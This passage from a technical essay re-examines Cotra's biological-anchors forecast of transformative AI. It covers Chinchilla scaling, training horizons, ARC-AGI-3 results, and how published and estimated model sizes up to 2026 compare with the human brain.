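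The second calculation is sound if Cotra has good grounds for her P that do not depend on how people trained networks in 2020. But her allowance for inefficient designs does depend on it. She made the transformative model ten times larger than the brain partly because of how capable she judged models like GPT-3 to be for their size. Chinchilla showed that GPT-3 was trained on about a twelfth of the data it could have used well, so it was a poor guide to what a network of its size can do. Better-trained networks would look more capable compared with the same animals, which should lower F and P.

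The Chinchilla result also belongs under her assumption that better algorithms lower the training requirement every year, because a better way to divide the same computation between parameters and data is an algorithmic improvement. Counting the result only through K and α includes the extra data but leaves out the benefit.

### Thousands of tokens per parameter

If training data grows in proportion to parameters, training computation grows as the square of model size. Commenters on nostalgebraist's post worked out from Hoffmann's figures that training Gopher on the optimal amount of data for its size would have taken 17 times the computation it received. With that much computation, DeepMind could have trained almost three models with 175 billion parameters, also optimally trained, and one commenter said he would much rather have those.

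Developers have since trained models, especially small ones, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how many data points Cotra's worked example would give for a model of the same size.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | By Cotra's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 10 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 9 |
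| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion total, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 22 total, 400 active | 7 |

Meta's three Llama models were trained on about the same amount of text, although the largest is 50 times the size of the smallest. The amount of data depended on how much good text Meta had collected, and its engineers chose the model sizes for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and its ratio of training tokens to parameters is close to Chinchilla's only if we count the parameters that are inactive for any given token.

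Meta could have used the computation that went into Llama 3 8B to train a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, that model would have been better, but it would have needed about ten times as much computation for each token it generated. A developer pays for training once and for running the model with every use, so a small model trained on more tokens than the rule recommends can be the cheaper product. As Allen-Zhu and Li mention in *Physics of Language Models*, several studies have found that smaller models can outperform larger ones when trained with much more computation. The penalty for training this way is also fairly steady. In experiments with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, loss falls with computation at about the same rate whether the ratio is high or low, and a higher ratio mostly shifts the whole curve.

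In practice, parameter count does not determine the amount of training data, since the number of tokens per parameter in the table varies by a factor of more than a thousand. This matters for a transformative model because a developer who expected to run millions of copies would have good reason to make it small and train it for longer. A model with 3e13 parameters could use the full 6e15 tokens at 200 per parameter, the ratio of Llama 3 70B. Training it would take a tenth of the computation that Chinchilla's rule gives for a model of Cotra's size. Nobody knows whether the smaller model would be good enough, but ruling it out would require an argument that a model with so few parameters can't do the job.

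### If the job needs the parameters

Kokotajlo offered such an argument in an exchange with nostalgebraist about Kaplan's laws. He had been uneasy about Cotra's use of them, and nostalgebraist shared the unease. Cotra assumes that about 1e15 parameters are necessary, then uses the scaling law to define good performance as whatever only a network of that size can reach, instead of starting from a task and working out how large a network it needs.

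A chart of loss against size and data changed Kokotajlo's mind. Lines of equal loss on the chart are nearly L-shaped. A network with 1e15 parameters and 1e12 tokens does only slightly better than one with 1e12 of each, because whichever is scarcer limits performance. Kokotajlo reasoned that the brain would not have so many synapses unless some of its abilities needed them. If transformative work depends on one of those abilities, a network that does the work needs a similar number of parameters. It also needs a matching amount of data, because otherwise a smaller network would do equally well. On this reading, the law can legitimately be used to get D from P.

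The argument holds if its premise about the brain does, but Kokotajlo himself thought that a brain free of biological constraints, such as noisy neurons that occasionally die, might manage with perhaps a hundredth as many parameters. If data scales in proportion to parameters, a model a hundredth the size needs a ten-thousandth of the training computation. A model with 3e12 parameters would need 6e13 tokens of data, well within the stock of public text.

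He also noticed that if the law applied to brains, a person would need about 1e15 data points in a lifetime of a billion seconds, or a million every second. To explain this puzzle, he considered that evolution might make up the difference through the genome, that people might learn from unusually well-chosen experience, or that the law might hold only for simple networks trained from scratch.

Nostalgebraist replied that the apparent match of one data point per parameter was an accident of units. Kaplan's team counted tokens, but they could equally have counted the passages of about 1,000 tokens that a model processes at once, and the same chart would then have shown 1e12 data points for 1e15 parameters. Changing the unit changes K but not α. Carrying K over to long horizons assumes that a model learning to run a company would need 20 companies' worth of experience per parameter, and a ratio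 of 20 tokens per parameter, measured on text prediction, gives no reason to think so.

Kokotajlo later found a figure of about 1e7 bits a second for the information reaching the brain, or 1e16 bits over a lifetime, which he considered more than enough data. But a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 16 bits, so at that rate 1e16 bits is only about 6e14 tokens, or two per synapse for a brain with 3e14 synapses. That happens to be Cotra's ratio, and is a tenth of Chinchilla's.

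Language alone gives a person far less data than the Chinchilla rule requires for a network the size of the brain. A person who took in five tokens a second without sleeping would reach 5e9 tokens in a billion seconds, or one for every 60,000 synapses. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough text for a network with 250 million parameters, which could not do a human job. So either the rest of a person's experience matters a great deal or the brain learns in a way that scaling laws do not describe.

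Both possibilities weaken the premise that the brain needs all its synapses. The trade-off between size and data was different for evolution than it is for an AI developer, since a larger brain uses more energy and a longer childhood gives an animal more time to die before it reproduces. If a longer childhood reduced fitness more than a larger brain did, natural selection would have favoured a large brain trained on little data, and a network with far more data might need fewer parameters. The developer would still need a lot of data, but the amount would depend on the network size they chose, and the synapse count would be only a rough upper limit on that size.

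## The short, medium and long horizons

A model's training cost depends on how many data points it needs and how long each one lasts. The three neural network anchors differ only in that length, called the effective horizon H. Cotra thought H could be anywhere from one subjective second to 32 subjective years, so she divided that span into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000.

| Anchor | Range of H (subjective seconds) | In everyday units | Median |
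|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1e3 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 1e3 to 1e6 | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 1e6 to 1e9 | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | about a year |

Within each range, Cotra gave every factor of ten the same probability. The three ranges together start close to the shortest horizons on which researchers were training models in 2020, and end at a horizon longer than people in the ancestral environment took to grow up and have children. Cotra's text gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, but this must be a misprint, because a range that began there would have a median of about two months. Epoch AI gives the lower end as 1e6 seconds, or about 12 days.

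### Seconds, days or years

The short range suits work where feedback comes almost at once. Cotra guessed that models with short horizons could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of paid human work. One of her examples is a customer service agent, a language model trained on internet text, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally with rewards for replies that customers or supervisors rate highly. The horizon is at most the length of a call, usually a few minutes. Cotra thought it would be far shorter, because much of the job is writing sensible English, which the model learns from feedback on every word, and because the right reply depends mostly on what the customer has just said. Copy-editing, arranging meetings, routine coding and factory jobs such as gluing or tying knots also consist of short, repetitive tasks.

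Cotra's case for the long range starts from how slowly AI learns. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, practised for 7,000 subjective years, while professional players train for a few. A single model that made the 2020 economy grow ten times as fast would have to take over a wide range of jobs or speed up research more than tenfold. Either would mean learning things outside its training data, so she thought it would have to learn about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that anyone would soon write such a learning method by hand, because the standard one, stochastic gradient descent, had not become dramatically more efficient in decades. She expected developers to use meta-learning instead, in which ordinary training produces a model with its own, better way of learning.

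In Cotra's view, evolution had done the same thing by producing brains that learn well. Dogs, for example, can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. A generation probably lasted months or years over the relevant part of evolutionary history, and natural selection needed about that long to favor the better learner of two similar animals. She took this length of time as a "naive" default for the horizon of meta-learning.

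Generation length is better evidence about how evolution works than about what meta-learning requires. An animal's genes get one result per lifetime, and that result depends on disease, weather and luck as well as on learning. A developer can give a model an unfamiliar task and, an hour later, score how well it has learned. The argument from generation length is a reason to take horizons of years seriously, but it doesn't show that shorter ones would fail.

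The medium range covers work that comes in episodes of hours or days, and work that seems to need years of feedback until a developer finds a way to get feedback sooner. A venture capitalist, for instance, studies one company, decides whether to invest, and moves on to the next. Law, medicine, consulting and IT support have similar episodes. Cotra makes no separate argument for this range.

She also lists several ways to shorten a horizon:

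- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then learn to produce the same decision directly. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned in roughly this way.
- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has mastered the rules of arithmetic can add numbers of any length.
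- The long part of a task may be simple. Cotra imagines a robot that gets a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is hard but gives quick feedback, while "keep going left" is easy to learn. If only one data point in a thousand has to cover the full 10,000 steps and the rest cover one, the average is 11 steps.

OpenAI Five is a real example of the last kind. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but the program became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes because its skill in fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

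### Averaging over many horizons

Most training mixes horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes continuously, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the whole game. Cotra considered three possible averages for this mixture.

If predicting text teaches a model most of the concepts it needs, and other skills take little extra data, H is near the bottom of the range. But if a fixed share of the data has to cover skills that take months to demonstrate, that share determines the average. For example, if 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last a second, H is about 3.7 days. Cotra leaned towards this view when she began her research and was very uncertain by the end.

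The amount of data might also shrink steadily as the horizon grows. Suppose there are ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. A share q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on, with the longest taking whatever is left. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. Nobody has measured q, and the training cost is about 150,000 times higher at 0.2 than at 0.8.

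### Training totals

With the values from Cotra's worked example and her central model size, F × K × P^α comes to about 6.5e30 FLOP for each subjective second of horizon. Multiplying by the median horizons gives these totals:

| Anchor | Central values multiplied (FLOP) | Cotra's median | Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2e32 | 1e31 | 1e32 |
| Medium | 2e35 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
| Long | 2e38 | 1e38 | 1e37 |

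Cotra's and Epoch AI's published medians for training computation agree only in the middle row. The three ranges for H have the same shape and lie exactly three orders of magnitude apart, and the rest of the formula is the same for each, so the medians should also lie three orders apart. Cotra's are about three and a half orders apart and Epoch AI's about two and a half. Medians of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would fit the method, and every published figure is within about half an order of magnitude of them. The differences therefore look like rounding, perhaps from reading values off a chart.

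On that reading, multiplying the central values gives about seven times each median, most likely because the worked example's K is high. A median K of about 240 would remove the discrepancy. But a reader's reconstruction of her distributions gives about 5e33 FLOP for the medium anchor, only a sixth of her figure. The exact source of the factor of seven is therefore unclear, but that factor is much smaller than the factor of 1,000 between successive anchors.

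### How horizon changes training in practice

The formula makes training computation strictly proportional to the horizon H. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested something close to this. In reinforcement learning, a program has to work out which of its past actions earned a reward, and this gets harder as rewards depend on actions further back.

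One experiment used a toy task in which the program sees a handwritten digit at each step, names it, and immediately gets a reward if it is right. To make learning harder, the researchers had the algorithm also credit each reward to earlier guesses, although only the latest one mattered. The horizon is roughly the number of guesses that share the credit, and the researchers varied it from 1 to 256. For each horizon, they counted how many digits the program had to see before it named 99% of them correctly.

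The count was close to a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The fixed part is what would be needed to learn the task even if the algorithm assigned credit perfectly. The proportional part is the extra data needed to average out the noise that wrongly assigned credit adds to each parameter update. The fit was worse at short horizons and for larger networks, perhaps because the settings were poorly tuned.

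Cotra's formula makes data proportional to the horizon length H, with no fixed part, so it can exaggerate the effect of a longer horizon. Suppose the fixed part of a task needs as much data as 100 steps of horizon. Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 100 then only about doubles the data, while lengthening it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the data by about 50. At long enough horizons, data becomes roughly proportional to H, but Hilton and colleagues did not know whether any realistic task reaches that point.

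Their toy task also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The digits are independent, rewards come at every step, and the program never has to explore. Cotra's H also covers rare and noisy rewards, which could raise the data requirement well above what the experiment suggests. The experiment's longest horizon was 256 steps, whereas her ranges span a factor of a billion.

The study also supports her assumption that the type of task can greatly change the data requirement. To use its computation efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits task with a horizon of one step. Lengthening the horizon in the toy task mostly shifted the relationship between model size and computation without changing its exponent. Across all the games and tasks, the best model size grew as computation to a power between 0.4 and 0.8, which corresponds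 to an α between 0.25 and 1.5. Hilton and colleagues warned against relying on these exponents, partly because they had not tuned a separate learning-rate schedule for each computing budget.

Later work suggests that reinforcement learning is regular enough for such formulas to be useful. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to results from two games and correctly predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more computation. Cotra extrapolates much further, as even her short-horizon median is more than seven orders of magnitude above the computation used to train GPT-3.

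### Pretraining, then reinforcement learning

Developers now train most leading language models in two stages. The first, pretraining on text prediction, has a horizon of one token. In the second, reinforcement learning, the reward comes only after a whole attempt at a task. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and those tokens count as data, the horizon is 33 to 42 subjective minutes, which is in the medium range.

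*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating the training computation for each stage separately, with its own horizon, although its writer had not tested this. By this method, a model may need only a little long-horizon training. If 1% of its data points last an hour and the rest last a second, the average is 37 seconds, which is close to the median of the short range. Yet about 97% of the training computation goes into the hour-long data points. To raise the average to the medium anchor's 8.8 hours, each data point in that 1% would have to last about 37 days.

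The post concludes that using a task's full length in the formula probably overestimates the cost of training. Someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback long before the company succeeds or fails. But nobody knows how to divide such a job into shorter tasks or how much each one matters, so the horizon is still hard to estimate. The writer leans towards shorter horizons because researchers have so often turned long problems into short ones.

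Developers can also change the horizon during training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a study of language-model agents that take many actions per task, cites Hilton and colleagues' result to support adapting the number of turns to the agent's competence instead of always allowing the maximum. Cotra thought tricks for shortening the horizon to a few minutes were more plausible by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would give short horizons more weight over time.

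The success of pretraining is evidence for the short range, but developers had to add a second training stage because predicting text alone did not produce everything they wanted. The important question is how much long-horizon data that stage needs as tasks get longer, and no public measurement covers tasks lasting weeks.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Cotra's example of a model that learns new video games has a horizon of one hour, which puts it in the medium range. Training it would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million. She used the example to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. The models might have been too small and the horizons too short, and nobody had a good reason to spend that much on training one.

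*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that allows a rough check. AI models and people play simple games without being told the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they wait for each move, so reflexes don't matter.

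The score measures how few actions a player needs the first time they play a game. For each level, it divides the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that everyone can solve every game.

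When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the test conditions ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In this second setting, at its highest level of reasoning effort, it took fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

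These conditions make a large difference. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with similar memory features. The very low scores in March may also have had more to do with visual perception than with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, which Gemini 3.1 Pro completed in full, although it had scored 0.40% on the benchmark itself. But the text versions could not reproduce spatial puzzles, and the public games are easier than those used for scoring.

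The later scores may overstate the ability to learn, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over the previous model, and it did worse than that model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder reports that this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

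ARC-AGI-3 also tests something easier than Cotra's example. People who finished a game took a median of 8.1 minutes, and with that horizon her formula gives about 3e24 FLOP instead of 2e25. The score counts actions, so it doesn't limit how long a model can think between them. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. The games also differ from commercial video games, which can take hours to learn and often need quick reactions.

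With those limits, the result counts partly against Cotra's figure and partly in favor of her method. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8e25 FLOP to train in 2024, almost twice what she estimated for the game-learning model. If total computation were enough, models should have matched people at quickly learning new games about two years before Astra did. But her estimate was for training directly on about 65 billion hours of unfamiliar games, and Meta trained its model on text. Models seem to have gained this ability, at least for short and simple games, with far less practice at learning games than that. This suggests that they can acquire some skill at learning by training on data with much shorter horizons. It doesn't show whether the same is true of learning a profession over several months.

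### METR's horizons and Alexander's review

The term "time horizon" now more often refers to a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that take skilled people a known time and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is a property of the finished model, whereas Cotra's H describes how long training has to wait for useful feedback. A model pretrained with a horizon of one token can still complete a programming task that takes a person several hours.

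The short-horizon anchor estimates that about 1e31 FLOP would be enough to train a transformative model if feedback came every 32 seconds or so. Nobody has trained a model with that much computation. In his February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats the anchor's horizon as comparable to the task lengths METR measures. He argues that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have moved on to tasks that take hours. But the anchor doesn't predict that a model will be transformative once it can do 32-second tasks. If anything, METR's results support the short range, since they show that models can do long tasks after training that consisted largely of short-horizon prediction.

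Alexander also thinks horizons of years are unlikely to be necessary, because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. He suggests that the average employee of an AI company may stay for less than a year and still do valuable work. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously speeding up its own development. Alexander concludes that, if so, all three anchors were wrong by at least an order of magnitude. He is comparing the guess with the medians, though, and a few weeks or months falls inside Cotra's long range, which begins at 1.7 weeks.

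Alexander thinks the choice of horizon is fairly unimportant, because the high and low anchors cancel out and the forecast barely changes if we keep only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days. Averaging the three horizons on a logarithmic scale, with Cotra's own weights, gives about five hours, which supports his view because it is close to the medium horizon's median of 8.8 hours. He also argues that the differences between horizons matter little compared with errors in the rate of algorithmic progress. Moving from one anchor to the next changes the forecast date by about three years if effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, as he reports, and by more than five years at the 3.6-fold growth he attributes to Cotra.

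One critic of the review objected to the cancelling, and imagined an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% but whose low scenario is the end of the world and whose high scenario is the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. The extremes might balance, but a government would have good reason to distrust the middle forecast too. The comparison is deliberately exaggerated and was aimed mainly at Cotra's evolution anchor. Horizons of seconds or years are not absurd in the same way, since pretraining has a horizon of one token and some human skills can only be judged after years.

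The critic is still right that balance is not evidence that the estimate is correct. Cotra's average falls near the middle because she divided the span into three equal parts and gave the most weight to the central one. Alexander himself acknowledges that the result may have been "just good luck".

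## Model sizes from 2020 to 2026 compared with the brain

GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1/1,700 of the 3e14 that Cotra took as the central size of a transformative model. Karnofsky thought models comparable in size to the human brain were likely to appear within the following decade or so. AI has since become far more capable, but published model sizes have grown only about tenfold.

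### Published sizes and estimates

Companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also publish the models' sizes. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, and Google published the size of PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their current leading models, so outsiders have to estimate them.

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its speed and price. At the time, GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million output tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30. A model of GPT-4's size could not comfortably run as fast as GPT-4o on the chips of 2024, so Erdil put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that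 he could be wrong by a factor of two. His figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion parameters, is widely reported, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* instead measures how many obscure facts a model can recall, such as the year a small museum opened. Across 93 open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by about 16 percentage points, so a closed model's score can be used to estimate its size. The 90% interval for these estimates is about a factor of three in either direction, and the calibration includes only two models above a trillion parameters. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 890 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion, probably because Opus 4.8 refuses more often, not because it is smaller.

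GPT-4o's recall score corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, twice Erdil's estimate. GPT-4's score corresponds to about 630 billion, a third of the reported 1.8 trillion. Both gaps fall within the stated errors, but they show that any single estimate is very uncertain.

The newest large model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026 with 1.1 trillion parameters, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). The table gives total parameters, with 90% intervals in brackets where available.

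| Model | Year | Total parameters | Basis | Times below 3e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | published | 1,700 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | published | 560 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | reported, unconfirmed | 170 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | published | 740 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | estimate from speed and price | 1,500 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | estimate from speed and price | 750 |
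| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | published | 450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | about 3.0 trillion (0.9 to 9.6) | estimate from recall | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1 trillion | published | 300 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | published | 190 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | about 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | estimate from recall | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | estimate from recall | 86 |
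| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | published | 290 |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 1.1 trillion | published | 270 |

The recall method also puts GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about 1 trillion parameters, and Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 Pro at about 1.4 trillion.

A trillion parameters is 1/300 of Cotra's central figure and a tenth of 1e13, the bottom of her range. None of the published sizes in the table reaches that range. Among the estimates, only the upper ends of the intervals for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 reach it.

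The closest match among animals is a mouse. Karnofsky treated a synapse as equivalent to a parameter and put a mouse's brain at about a trillion synapses, a figure he took from Wikipedia. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) gives a mouse 70 to 100 million neurons, about a thousandth of the human number. If synapses scale in the same proportion, a mouse has roughly 1e11 to 1e12 of them. Karnofsky's figure is at the upper end of that range, and GPT-3's parameter count was already within it.

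Karnofsky's comparison left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of the largest open-weight models of 2026 have this design. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, about 1/5,500 of Cotra's central figure and less than a third of the size of GPT-3. Counting only the parameters used per token, PaLM is still the largest published model in the table.

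### Computation per subjective second

Comparing computation avoids the question of how to count idle parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter and four tokens per subjective second, the published figures give these inference costs:

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP per subjective second | Times below 1e16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 1.4e12 | 7,100 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 4.3e12 | 2,300 |
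| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 3.2e12 | 3,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 3.0e11 | 34,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 49 to 52 billion | about 4e11 | 25,000 |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 55 billion | 4.4e11 | 23,000 |

Among these models, inference compute peaked with PaLM and then fell about tenfold, moving away from Cotra's 1e16. Scaling Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain down to a mouse gives about 1e12 FLOP/s by neuron count, or 1e13 by Karnofsky's synapse counts. Ergo is therefore somewhat below a mouse on this measure. The same calculation isn't possible for the leading closed models because their active parameter counts are unknown.

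Hidden reasoning narrows the gap if we count computation per second of human working time. A model of Ergo's size that writes 100,000 tokens on a problem that takes a person ten minutes uses about 1.8e13 FLOP for each second the person works. That is still about 50 times below the brain's 1e15 and 550 times below 1e16. To reach 1e16, the model would have to write about 91,000 tokens for each second the person works.

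Modern chips could supply as much computation as the brain if the model were larger. On Amazon's fastest hardware, Ergo writes about 2,200 tokens a second, hundreds of times faster than a person reads. Running this small network at that speed takes 2.4e14 FLOP/s, a quarter of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

### Why models stopped growing

Language models grew very quickly at first. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 1,500 times as many. GPT-4 came less than three years after GPT-3 and, by the unconfirmed figure, was ten times larger. If models had kept growing at the rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest at the end of 2026 would have about 40 trillion parameters, well inside Cotra's range. But Erdil judged in December 2024 that the leading models had shrunk to about a tenth of GPT-4's size.

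Part of the reason was the switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, which favours smaller models trained on more text. Erdil points out that this switch can happen only once.

Demand for the models had a more lasting effect on their size. Until 2023, developers mostly tried to reach a given level of ability with as little training computation as possible. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, running the models became a large share of the cost, which favoured small models trained on more data per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio. Erdil gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took much more training computation than Llama 2 70B but has the same number of parameters.

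Hidden reasoning strengthened the incentive to keep models small. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token its user sees, the developer pays for eleven tokens instead of one, and users wait longer for the answer. A smaller model generates each token faster and at lower cost.

Developers also found ways to use more training computation without adding parameters. A model can generate its own training data, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself, and in reinforcement learning it generates whole attempts at a task. Each useful token then takes far more computation than one copied from the internet. Further training also improved Mistral's Large 4 without enlarging it. Mistral released the model's parameters on 29 October 2026, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training had raised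 its scores in coding and cyber defence.

Memory is the remaining obstacle, and a severe one for a model the size of a brain. Ergo's smallest download is 626 gigabytes, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, so it fits on five of Nvidia's H200 chips. A model with 3e14 parameters in the same format would fill about 1,200 of them. Running a dense model of that size at human reading speed would take only about 2.4e15 FLOP/s, which 24 of the V100 chips of 2020 could supply, so most of the hardware would be needed to store the model. A company can spread the cost of that hardware over many users, but only if enough of them will pay for such a large model.

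Erdil estimated that a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to about 100 trillion parameters, would write 10 to 20 tokens a second at a price of about $3,000 per million tokens. An hour of output at human reading speed is 14,400 to 18,000 tokens, which would cost $43 to $54, close to the hourly wage of a skilled worker. Ergo's price for the same amount of text is about five cents. Erdil guessed that for most customers, models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and longer chains of reasoning would be better than a 100-trillion-parameter model.

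He did not expect models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. The recall estimates are too uncertain to show whether he was right. They are about 2 trillion parameters for GPT-5 and about 850 billion for Claude Opus 4.1, with intervals that extend to both sides of GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. GPT-5.5, at an estimated 4.7 trillion, looks like a return to growth, but it is only two to three times the reported size of GPT-4, which came out three years earlier.

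### Ability per parameter

Smaller models have become much better. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, had 540 billion parameters. Scientific American reported that by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion had done it, a 142-fold reduction. If the two models came out about two years apart, the size needed for this score halved every three and a half months.

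Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the trend more systematically. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula for how errors fell as model size and training data increased. They then used established open models to relate errors to scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. This let them calculate how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to match any given model's score. They called this the given model's effective size, and divided it by the model's real size to get its "capability density". A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4.

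Among 29 open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, a model almost three times as large released four months earlier. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) still starts from the 3.3-month figure.

The result is a limited guide to the size of a transformative model. If the size needed for every ability had halved every 3.3 months since the start of 2023, Cotra's 3e14 parameters would have shrunk to about 13 billion by the end of 2026. Anyone can download models that large, and none of them is transformative. The trend describes the best small models on tests that many developers aim for, and Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on the tests and reference models chosen.

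Part of the gain also comes from extra training. Because every model is compared with a reference trained on a trillion tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion gets a higher density even if its design is no better. This is a saving for whoever runs the model, but a developer can repeat it only by finding more useful data. Xiao and colleagues also found that compressing a finished model usually lowers its density. This makes the role of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, less clear. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled.

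*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested whether the trend also holds for stored facts. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models of the same size recalled almost no more than older ones. The score rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas the density trend predicted 1.29. Abilities that depend on reasoning behaved very differently:

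| Test | What it mainly measures | Gain per month at the same size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science questions | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder knowledge and reasoning questions | 0.82 |
| MMLU | general knowledge and reasoning | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 0.03 |

The samples are small, with 30 models for GPQA Diamond and 10 for SimpleQA, and the models' developers reported the scores. Some of the gain on science questions probably also comes from models writing out long chains of reasoning, which takes more computation per question. Still, the contrast fits the explanation that a model can learn a shorter way to solve an equation but has to store facts it cannot work out, such as the year an obscure museum opened.

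A model can look up facts it has not memorised, so how much this limits small models depends on the work. The model size needed for transformative work could continue to fall if the work depends mainly on reasoning, but it will fall less if workers must have a great deal of knowledge in mind to notice connections.

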